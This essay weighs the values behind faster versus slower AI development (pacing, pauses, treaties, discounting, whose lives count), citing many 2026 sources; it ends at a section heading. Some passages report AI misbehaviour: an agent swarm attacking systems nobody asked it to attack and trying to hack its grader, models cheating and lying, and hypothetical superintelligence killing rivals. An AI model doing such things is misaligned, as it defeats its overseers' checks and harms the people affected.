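# More machine intelligence and science, or slower AI: the values behind the choice

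## What the choice is, and which parts of it are value judgements

Some people want artificial intelligence (AI) to become more capable as fast as possible, while others want its progress to slow down or stop for a while. The first group hopes for faster science, which would bring cures and greater wealth. The second fears an irreversible disaster and wants the public to have time to decide. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what matters, and they can easily argue about one while differing over the other.

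Suppose a woman of 58 has motor neurone disease, which usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. AI might help researchers find a cure, and if it does, her survival depends on when they find it. Her government proposes to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, so that the models it expects in 2028 arrive in 2033. It wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill her, her daughter and everyone else. Near the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that asks for slower AI, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that his own father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and stands to gain financially from its growth.

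The choice has become pressing because AI is advancing quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Those companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which is called recursive self-improvement. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that unreleased Anthropic models recently found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. In *AI #195*, a weekly survey of AI news, Zvi (2026) says that if trends continue, superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

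### From open competition to a ban

The policies on offer differ in how far they would hold AI back from the speed that competition between companies and countries would produce.

At the fast end, governments let competition set the pace of AI development, or speed it up further. The best-known statement of this outlook is a 2023 manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with texts from two rival camps. It quotes the manifesto's belief that "everything good is downstream of growth" and identifies the future it opposes as one of stagnation, fear and regulatory overreach. American policy is near this end. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent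 board oversight but leaves enforcement to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". President Trump has said he worries that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

Pacing limits how fast the most capable models improve, without stopping their development. Support for it grew quickly. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government for tools to slow AI if the need arose, though not to slow it yet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by mid-September the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Eleven weeks later,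 VandeHei and Allen noted, no new law had followed.

How much pacing slows AI depends on the limit. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, calculates that if six more generations of models separate today's from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total. He had earlier compared pacing to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after seeing the 14-day figure he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs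 the president's science and technology council, criticises pacing from the opposite side. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or deploying more capable models. It can last for a fixed term or until a condition is met, such as evidence that developers can control what they have built. Small pauses already happen. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. An industry-wide pause would need a way for each company to check that its rivals had stopped. According to Scientific American, Anthropic once suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing, loosely modelled on missile treaties. The magazine also quoted a mathematician who doubted that the company meant it. Amodei (2026),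 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable.

The slowest option is an indefinite ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now, without waiting for another warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who made the case to a wide public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would extend a global ban to the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI and to research on better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that their treaty would have no end date, but that they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. He makes this point in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper that compares how earlier and later dates would affect people now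 alive.

So "more intelligence" and "slower AI" are best read as directions along this range. Someone can hope that superintelligence arrives one day and still vote to put it off. OpenAI, which sells AI, says in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and gives this as its reason both to keep building and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Someone who favours slower AI may also be closer to an opponent than to another supporter. A supporter of 14-day waits, for example, is closer to Sacks than to Häggström, at least in what would happen to the models.

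The range covers how fast AI should advance but not which kinds should be built. The investor Geoff Ralston grants that advanced AI will save lives, but argues in *Stop!* (2026) that specialised models can do this without general superintelligence. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If he is right, the patient might lose little if frontier development halted. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe a camp of critical scholars concerned with surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias in the AI that already exists. These scholars object to whom the technology serves, and slowing its development would not address that objection.

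### What evidence could settle

To judge the proposal, the patient needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, how much five years of delay would reduce that likelihood, and how much science would be lost to the delay, including the science that might save her. These are factual questions, and their answers don't depend on what anyone wants.

Supporters of delay worry most about an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The damage would be permanent, as when a flood carries away a farm's soil and not just one year's harvest.

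Much of the argument about its likelihood concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. A builder who leaves out the insulation because he was told to finish by Friday has followed the instruction but hasn't done what the client intended. Nobody yet knows how to rule out the same kind of failure in an AI system far more capable than the people checking it. But alignment alone would not remove the danger. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that a dictator or a doomsday cult could do terrible damage with a perfectly obedient and extraordinarily powerful system.

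Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, also offers an explanation for why well-informed people give such different odds. Years of training leave experts with different intuitions. Physicists and chemists have a feel for how much destructive potential is hidden in matter, while economists, he suspects, mostly do not. Argument has trouble closing this gap because sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed route from superintelligence to extinction, and any route a person can describe in detail is one that did not take superhuman intelligence to find. Such a route cannot be an example of the thing in dispute. This explains why the evidence is thin, but it is not a reason to think the risk is high.

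Amodei says the likelihood of catastrophe depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and rejects the picture of it as a roll of cosmic dice. If so, nobody can estimate that likelihood without specifying a policy, and it is more useful to estimate how much a delay would change it. That effect depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach people much about the dangers of strong ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. A delay that only careful developers observed could do much less, or could let careless ones take the lead. The effect of such a delay is also a factual question, and it is hard to answer.

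The loss to science is no easier to estimate. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up research greatly, but he takes seriously the objection that research depends on more than intelligence. Some observations take years. A drug for motor neurone disease has to go through trials in patients, and if those take most of the time, a five-year delay in frontier AI may delay the cure by less than five years, though it may also delay it by the full five.

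### What evidence could not settle

Suppose the patient had certain answers to all of this. She would still have to decide what the answers were worth.

The largest of these decisions is whose lives count. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would, as far as anyone can tell, have lived happily. On a person-affecting view, their decision does not make the world worse, at least not on the child's account, because only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, count. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might or might not come to exist count as well, so the absence of the child's happy life is a loss even though nobody exists to suffer it. Human extinction would prevent an enormous number of such lives, so a person's answer about the couple can greatly affect how bad they think extinction would be.

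How to weigh a risk to everyone against benefits to many is also a value judgement, which arithmetic can't settle. A certainty that 80 million people die and a 1 per cent chance that all 8 billion do have the same expected number of deaths, so some people treat them as equally bad. Others think the gamble is far worse, because 80 million deaths would leave survivors to mourn and rebuild, while 8 billion would leave none. Still others prefer the gamble because it will probably kill nobody.

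Something has instrumental value if it helps bring about something else, as a bus ticket does, and intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, as an evening with an old friend is. Most of the case for faster science treats knowledge as instrumentally valuable, because it leads to cures and wealth. Someone who thinks that understanding the universe is worthwhile even if no one ever uses the result has another reason for speed, though a weaker one if the knowledge could still be discovered in fifty years.

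Making the choice requires a judgement about how much the timing of a benefit matters. Discounting means counting a later benefit for less than an earlier one, as a child does who takes one sweet today over two tomorrow. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit 23 years away counts for about half. Bostrom separates this pure preference for the near future from the ordinary worry that one may not live to enjoy what comes later. The patient wants the cure soon almost entirely because she will otherwise be dead, and she need not think next year matters less than this one.

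Some questions are partly factual and partly value judgements. If AI systems came to run the world competently and kindly, while people lived in comfort and decided nothing of importance, historians could agree on every detail of how it happened and still disagree about whether it was a success or an existential catastrophe. This is because "humanity's prospects" already contains a view about what those prospects ought to be. OpenAI's insistence that people stay in control is a position on this question, and no test of a model could confirm it.

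### Two people and one set of numbers

Ruth and Walter are hypothetical people, and most of their numbers are invented. Both believe that AI has a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone at the present pace, and that a five-year delay would reduce this to 5 per cent. They accept Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or about 310 million over five years. They also make the very generous assumption that medicine from faster AI would prevent half of those deaths, or 155 million. They count every death equally, regardless of age.

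Ruth holds a person-affecting view. She calculates that the delay saves 1 per cent of the 8 billion people now alive, an expected 80 million, but loses 155 million, so she opposes it. Walter holds an impersonal view and thinks that another 100 billion people could live if humanity survives. Counting 1 per cent of them adds a billion to the number the delay saves, so he supports it. They already agree on everything an experiment might show, so no experiment could settle their disagreement.

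Ruth and Walter could also change their beliefs while keeping their values. Ruth's break-even point is a risk reduction of just under two percentage points, because 155 million is a little less than 2 per cent of 8 billion. If she becomes convinced that five years of safety work would cut the risk by three points, the expected saving rises to 240 million living people and she switches to favouring delay. If Walter comes to believe that the delay would cut the risk by only a fifth of a point, it still saves 216 million present and future lives on his count, so he continues to favour it. They now both vote for delay, although Ruth's estimate of the risk reduction is fifteen times Walter's and they still disagree about whose lives count.

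Few people hold either view in this pure form. Bostrom based his timing paper on the person-affecting view, but in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* he wrote that he would not endorse it all things considered, and that it may be one component of a more plausible mixture. The view is also easy to confuse with self-interest, but Ruth gives every living person the same weight, while a selfish person counts only themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay about when to deploy AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even riskier gambles.

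How much riskier depends on how long they can expect to live anyway. Suppose frontier AI at its present pace gives the patient a one-in-five chance of a cure in time, and a five-year delay gives her none. Thinking only of herself, she would be giving up nearly all her hope of survival to reduce by one percentage point a danger she would probably not live to face. Her daughter, who is thirty and healthy, would lose very little by waiting, and the lower risk would improve her chance of living the fifty or so years she can still expect.

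## The case for more machine intelligence and more science

The patient with motor neurone disease wants faster science because she may not live without it. People who favour speed think almost everyone has a reason of the same kind, though usually a less urgent one. Their argument has six steps:

1. Most past gains in health and wealth came from people applying their intelligence to the world, largely through science.
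2. Human intelligence is scarce and costly.
3. Machines can make intelligence cheap and abundant.
4. More intelligence would overcome much of what still harms people, including disease, ageing, poverty and dangers to civilisation such as pandemics.
5. Slowing AI therefore has victims, namely the people whom faster progress would have saved.
6. The harm to those people outweighs whatever safety the delay would buy.

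The first four steps are factual claims that evidence could support or undermine. The fifth is also factual if it means only that some people would die who would otherwise have lived. Calling them victims adds the value judgement that somebody has wronged them or at least owes them a justification. The last step combines an estimate of how much a delay would improve safety with a judgement about what that improvement is worth.

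Many supporters of slower AI accept most of this argument and disagree only with its conclusion. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He added that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

### Making intelligence cheap

Andrew Ng (2024) gives the argument in its simplest form in *The World Needs More Intelligence*. Ng is a computer scientist who teaches AI online and invests in companies that use it. When he talks to regulators and journalists, he likes to return to the question "Are we better off with more, or less, intelligence in the world?", and he answers that we are better off with more. A skilled doctor or a patient tutor costs a great deal to feed, raise and train, so few people can hire one whenever they need to. AI could give everyone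 that kind of help cheaply. Ng grants that societies would still have to share the wealth, deal with the effects on jobs and stop people from using AI for evil purposes.

Ng defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make good decisions. This makes more intelligence desirable almost by definition, and it excludes a system that carries out a bad plan brilliantly. His question also leaves out speed, so someone who supports a five-year delay can give the same answer he does.

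Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote the 2023 manifesto, made the historical argument a few months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published. Without intelligence, he writes, we would all still be living in mud huts. He estimates that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He adds that more intelligent people tend to do better at work, earn more, stay healthier and live longer. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation.

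The evidence about individuals supports the case less strongly than the history does. Some of the advantages on Andreessen's list, such as occupational status, come from outdoing other people, and making everyone cleverer would not create more top jobs. Medicine doesn't have this problem, because people can recover from illness without making others worse off.

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system can do damage whether or not it is alive or has goals. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them, though nobody was hurt.

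### A century of biology in ten years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tries to work out how much faster science would go, which neither Ng nor Andreessen does. He imagines an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

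He then asks what would limit such a country. Extra intelligence doesn't help a biologist who is waiting for cells to grow, just as extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Besides slow experiments, his list includes missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

Even so, he thinks biology could go much faster. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are usually new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Several things suggest to him that a shortage of talent holds them back:

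- A small number of researchers make them, and often the same people make more than one.
- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Many don't depend on one another, so a larger workforce could pursue them at the same time.

Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others. A weakness in his evidence is that a list of famous discoveries doesn't show how many equally clever people failed because the measurements they needed didn't exist.

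The patient would also have to wait for clinical trials. Amodei attributes much of this delay to drugs that barely work, because researchers need a huge number of patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. If he is right, a drug that clearly stopped motor neurone disease might reach her in about a year, while one that slowed it slightly could take much longer.

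Within those 5 to 10 years, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and thinks it could reduce cancer deaths and new cases by 95 per cent or more. He also expects it to prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness, and he suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he considers another doubling "on trend". But as he acknowledges, most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly in childhood. A child who survives measles gains decades of life without ageing any more slowly, so the earlier gain is weak evidence about whether medicine can slow ageing.

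Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend heavily on human institutions and corruption can make a good plan fail. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is for poor countries' economies to grow by 20 per cent a year. He hopes AI-assisted economic policy could produce the growth of about 10 per cent that several East Asian economies once sustained, and that the spread of new technology could add another 10 percentage points. Ten years at 20 per cent would raise income in sub-Saharan Africa about sixfold, to roughly $12,400 per person, close to China's level now. He also guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

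He doesn't extend this optimism to war and tyranny. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace or democracy, because it can help every side in a conflict. So the claim that more intelligence would overcome the remaining dangers to civilisation is more convincing for natural pandemics than for wars or engineered pandemics, where attackers can use AI too.

### Delay and killing

If Amodei is even roughly right about medicine, delaying AI would mean that some people die of diseases it would have cured. In his manifesto, Andreessen wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes. 404 Media reproduced another passage, in which he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing the AI that would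 have saved those people is "a form of murder".

A writer for Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people specifically want to slow AI in medicine, but a limit on frontier models could still affect it. Amodei expects the large gains to come from AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments. That would take a very capable general model, not the specialised ones Ralston has in mind.

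Murder normally involves an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and supporters of slower AI don't want patients to die. Andreessen may have meant only that slowing AI is almost as bad as murder. A common objection is that failing to save someone is not as bad as killing them, so walking past a drowning swimmer is terrible but not as bad as drowning her. This doesn't fully answer Andreessen, because a government that halts AI research does more than fail to help. It is closer to a man who stops a lifeguard from reaching the swimmer, and many people would blame him almost as much as if he had drowned her himself.

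How much they should blame him depends on his reason. Suppose the lifeguard could reach the swimmer in time only by driving a motorboat at full speed through a crowd of bathers, and the man made the lifeguard wait until they had moved. The swimmer might die because of the wait, but hardly anyone would call it murder, even if the boat would have missed everyone. Supporters of slower AI think they are in this man's position. They may be wrong about how many bathers are in the water, but misjudging the risk is different from being indifferent to the swimmer.

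The Fortune writer also asked about the lives that AI could end. Delaying AI and refusing to delay it can both have a large expected number of deaths, as in the example of Ruth and Walter. If adopting a policy with expected deaths is murder, then both choices are murder, and the word doesn't help anyone decide between them.

These objections don't refute a more modest claim, that a government slowing AI would owe the 58-year-old patient an explanation of what the delay achieved. Drug regulators hold medicines back until researchers have tested them, and some patients die waiting for a medicine that turns out to work. Few people call the regulators murderers, but those patients still lost something because of the regulators' decision, and their families can reasonably ask what the delay achieved.

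### If the world won't stand still

In a blog essay, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that holding back AI would not preserve the familiar present. Nearly all living Americans, he wrote, have known only a world in which their country dominates much of the globe and technology does not change in truly radical ways. He thought AI would bring radical change, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance. Since he expected upheaval anyway, he asked, "do we at least get something for our trouble?" He believed that AI would give us cheaper intelligence, help against other threats to humanity's survival and perhaps a longer period of American leadership.

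Cowen is right that a risky option can be worth taking when the alternative is not safe either. A family whose house is slipping towards the sea can't refuse to move just because the new house may have faults, but they may have time to get it surveyed first. Similarly, his argument rules out holding AI back forever, but not delaying it. To rule out a delay, he also claims that China could take the lead while America waited and that international cooperation is not realistic. Whether these political claims are true doesn't depend on whether the period of calm is ending.

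Cowen also argues from the history of the printing press. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he connects it with the religious wars of early modern Europe. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw these effects. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose the press without hesitation. Andreessen argues similarly that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic.

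Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, accepts this reasoning for almost all past technology and for AI in the short term. He doesn't accept it for AI beyond a certain level of capability, because he thinks such AI would be more than a tool. Unlike a printing press, which prints only what somebody sets in type, an AI system smarter than any human might choose its own methods and act on them.

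The historical record has other limits as evidence. It can't include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would be left to write about it. A good outcome also doesn't show that haste was wise, since the printing press might have done as much good and less harm if it had spread twenty years later. Defenders of speed can reply that delay also causes deaths, which history books don't record. If biologists could have developed CRISPR gene editing many years sooner, some patients it might have saved died in the meantime.

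Cowen's most disputed claim is that, because nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, every specific scenario is unlikely, including those in which AI destroys humanity. He warns that destruction is easier to describe than success, so the longer people discuss the future, the more pessimistic they become. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI's long-run effects and concludes that we should go ahead with developing it.

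The blogger Scott Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Cowen had already imagined readers asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, and had replied that staying on the ground is not an option. This repeats his argument about the end of stability and has the same gap, because passengers who have to fly may still be able to wait for an inspection.

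Mowshowitz was puzzled that uncertainty should be a reason to discount a risk, when people usually treat it as a reason for care. He also argued that the danger doesn't depend on any particular scenario, because once the intelligence that shapes the world is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible by his values, even if many of the details are wrong. When there are many possible disasters, it can be likely that one of them will happen even if each is unlikely, just as one lottery ticket wins although each is unlikely to. His claim that most outcomes are terrible still needs support, and Cowen can reasonably doubt that anyone knows the range of outcomes well enough to say what most of them are like.

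Radical agnosticism, applied consistently, would make people less sure of both disaster and success. Cowen doesn't apply it to his own forecast that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. If he bases that forecast on fire and the printing press, he is assuming that AI resembles them, and his appeal to uncertainty adds nothing to the argument.

More recently Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that they already had. Most of the investment advice he had heard from them was optimistic, and tips such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia had paid off well. Both the worriers and the enthusiasts expect AI to become very powerful, and for most investors that matters more than whether the chance of extinction is 5 per cent or 85. Share prices are therefore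 a poor test of who is right about extinction, especially since nobody would survive to profit from betting on it.

### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

When the heads of the leading labs endorsed pacing in September 2026, some critics questioned their motives. One was Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI since before it had its current name and founded an AI venture, SingularityNET. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) agrees that the risks are real and that developers are not taking adequate care, though he rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis as "extremely incorrect". He complains that sincere worry is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism.

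In his account, evolution gave people both selfish and group-minded motives. Living among millions of strangers made these motives harder to reconcile, and people came to tell themselves flattering stories about how well they reconcile them. He thinks evil arises when a person, company or country loses its balance, either by guarding its own boundaries too rigidly or by trying to transform itself too much, usually while competing for limited resources. He therefore has little faith in putting the right people in charge of AI, since anyone can lose that balance.

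If Goertzel is right, outsiders should check any slowdown the companies run. But people with mixed motives can still give good advice. His theory also counts against racing, because companies that lose their balance under competition are likely to be least trustworthy when they compete hardest.

Ben Thompson (2026) allows in *Frontier Overhangs* that the labs may be sincere, but argues that pacing AI development would also help them strategically. It would give them time to reduce the imbalances, or "overhangs", that advances in their models have caused.

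Some people support pacing AI development because they want more machine intelligence. Rao (2026) sums up the idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If steadier development avoided serious setbacks, powerful AI could arrive sooner with limits than without them. Pacing would then harm fewer people than the simple argument for speed implies, and possibly no one.

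Amodei favours pacing but opposes a pause, partly because of AI's benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him giving two other reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If safety takes longer than Amodei thinks, going ahead soon is more dangerous, but waiting until AI is safe would also lead to more deaths that AI could have prevented.

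The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, opposes a pause more strongly, reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and a pause could easily lead to that outcome. AI progress is driven by the long-run improvement of computer chips, known as Moore's law, and by a surge of investment that depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of the market. A pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest dry up, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

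This is a better argument against an open-ended pause than against pacing, which would let companies go on selling improved models. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that even with a pause, the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

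Her reply works well against the fear that humanity would never build superintelligence. It is less comforting to people who are already old or ill, because they could die before even a temporary winter ended. If investors took ten years to come back, the patient would almost certainly be dead, though her daughter would be forty and could still expect to benefit.

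## The case for slower AI

Many supporters of slower AI think humanity can have nearly all the benefits later, as long as nothing goes permanently wrong first. They usually add that researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer. Some also argue that people and institutions need time to adapt and to keep control of their lives, even if AI poses no danger of extinction.

These arguments can succeed or fail separately. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction may still want schools and courts to have a few more years to adjust. A person who thinks no amount of research will make superintelligence safe has a strong reason to want a ban, but little use for a two-year delay.

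### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and knowledge like today's, everyone will die. To prevent this, Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They explain that an AI model's behaviour comes from an automatic training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal.

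Developers have not fully managed to stop current models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when a system is so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include their survival. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive AI's other dangers, such as economic upheaval, war and misuse.

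An invented example shows why it matters whether people can undo a mistake. Suppose safe superintelligence is worth 100 points, a catastrophe is worth minus 500, and the first design has a one-in-ten chance of being catastrophic. Building it now is worth 40 points on average, which is better than never building it. But if waiting five years would take 5 points off the benefit and reveal whether the design is safe, waiting is worth 85.5 points, because people would build a safe design and abandon a dangerous one. If a bad design did only 5 points of damage before someone switched it off, building it now would be worth 89.5 points, which is better than waiting, because people could learn by trying.

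So waiting can be right even for someone who expects AI to turn out well, but only if people learn something in the meantime. If nobody knows more about the design after five years, waiting is worth only 35.5 points, less than building at once.

The example also assumes that the benefit will still be available after a delay. That is mostly true for humanity as a whole, but the patient will have died by then. Her death would be as irreversible as extinction, though only one person would die. Anyone who defends delay because humanity can make up lost time has to admit that some people won't live long enough to benefit.

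### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join.

The treaty would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that limit. Anyone using between a hundredth of the limit and the limit itself would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power.

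Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has drawbacks. The world would give up some useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and the agreement could create some opportunities for authoritarian power, though they think the present course would create more. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks. Governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

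The comparison with nuclear power supports strict rules more clearly than it supports a halt, since many governments that regulate reactors also let companies build them. But those companies must show that a reactor is safe before they switch it on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, wants a similar rule for AI. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to satisfy a neutral third party before it goes ahead. If nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, such a rule would amount to a halt until somebody can.

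### What people could do with extra time

Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they take enough care, and he wants to slow down so that they can take that care.

Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He writes that using that year's models to learn about the dangers of advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable of deception and cyberattacks, so researchers can study these dangers directly.

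Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that as late as January 2026, Amodei considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of agents that attacked other computer systems made him fear what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do.

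He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that someone can check whether they keep their promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

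In November he added an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The government could block a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or releasing it. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones.

Anthropic has voluntarily started on some of this, beyond the 14-day wait and the six-week delay to its next model. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and is now moving over 100 more. It has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Amodei calls these measures experiments and doesn't promise to keep them.

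Such measures may buy less time than they seem to. Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how far each would push back two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

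He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to the first stage of training would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the last is a little too low. Even the longer wait is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Amodei's other proposals, such as blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities, would have to provide the rest of that time.

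Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI helping with the safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good management and moderate caution will make AI safe. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, told Reed in an interview that he expects the leading companies' plans to rely on training a model's character, using models to supervise models, and a lot of monitoring.

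Developers can improve all of these gradually. If gradual improvement is enough, as when better hygiene prevented many hospital deaths, one more year could save a great many lives. If alignment needs a discovery that nobody has made, the extra year may produce nothing, which would weaken the case for a short delay and strengthen the case for a long one.

### Amodei's interests and his objection to a pause

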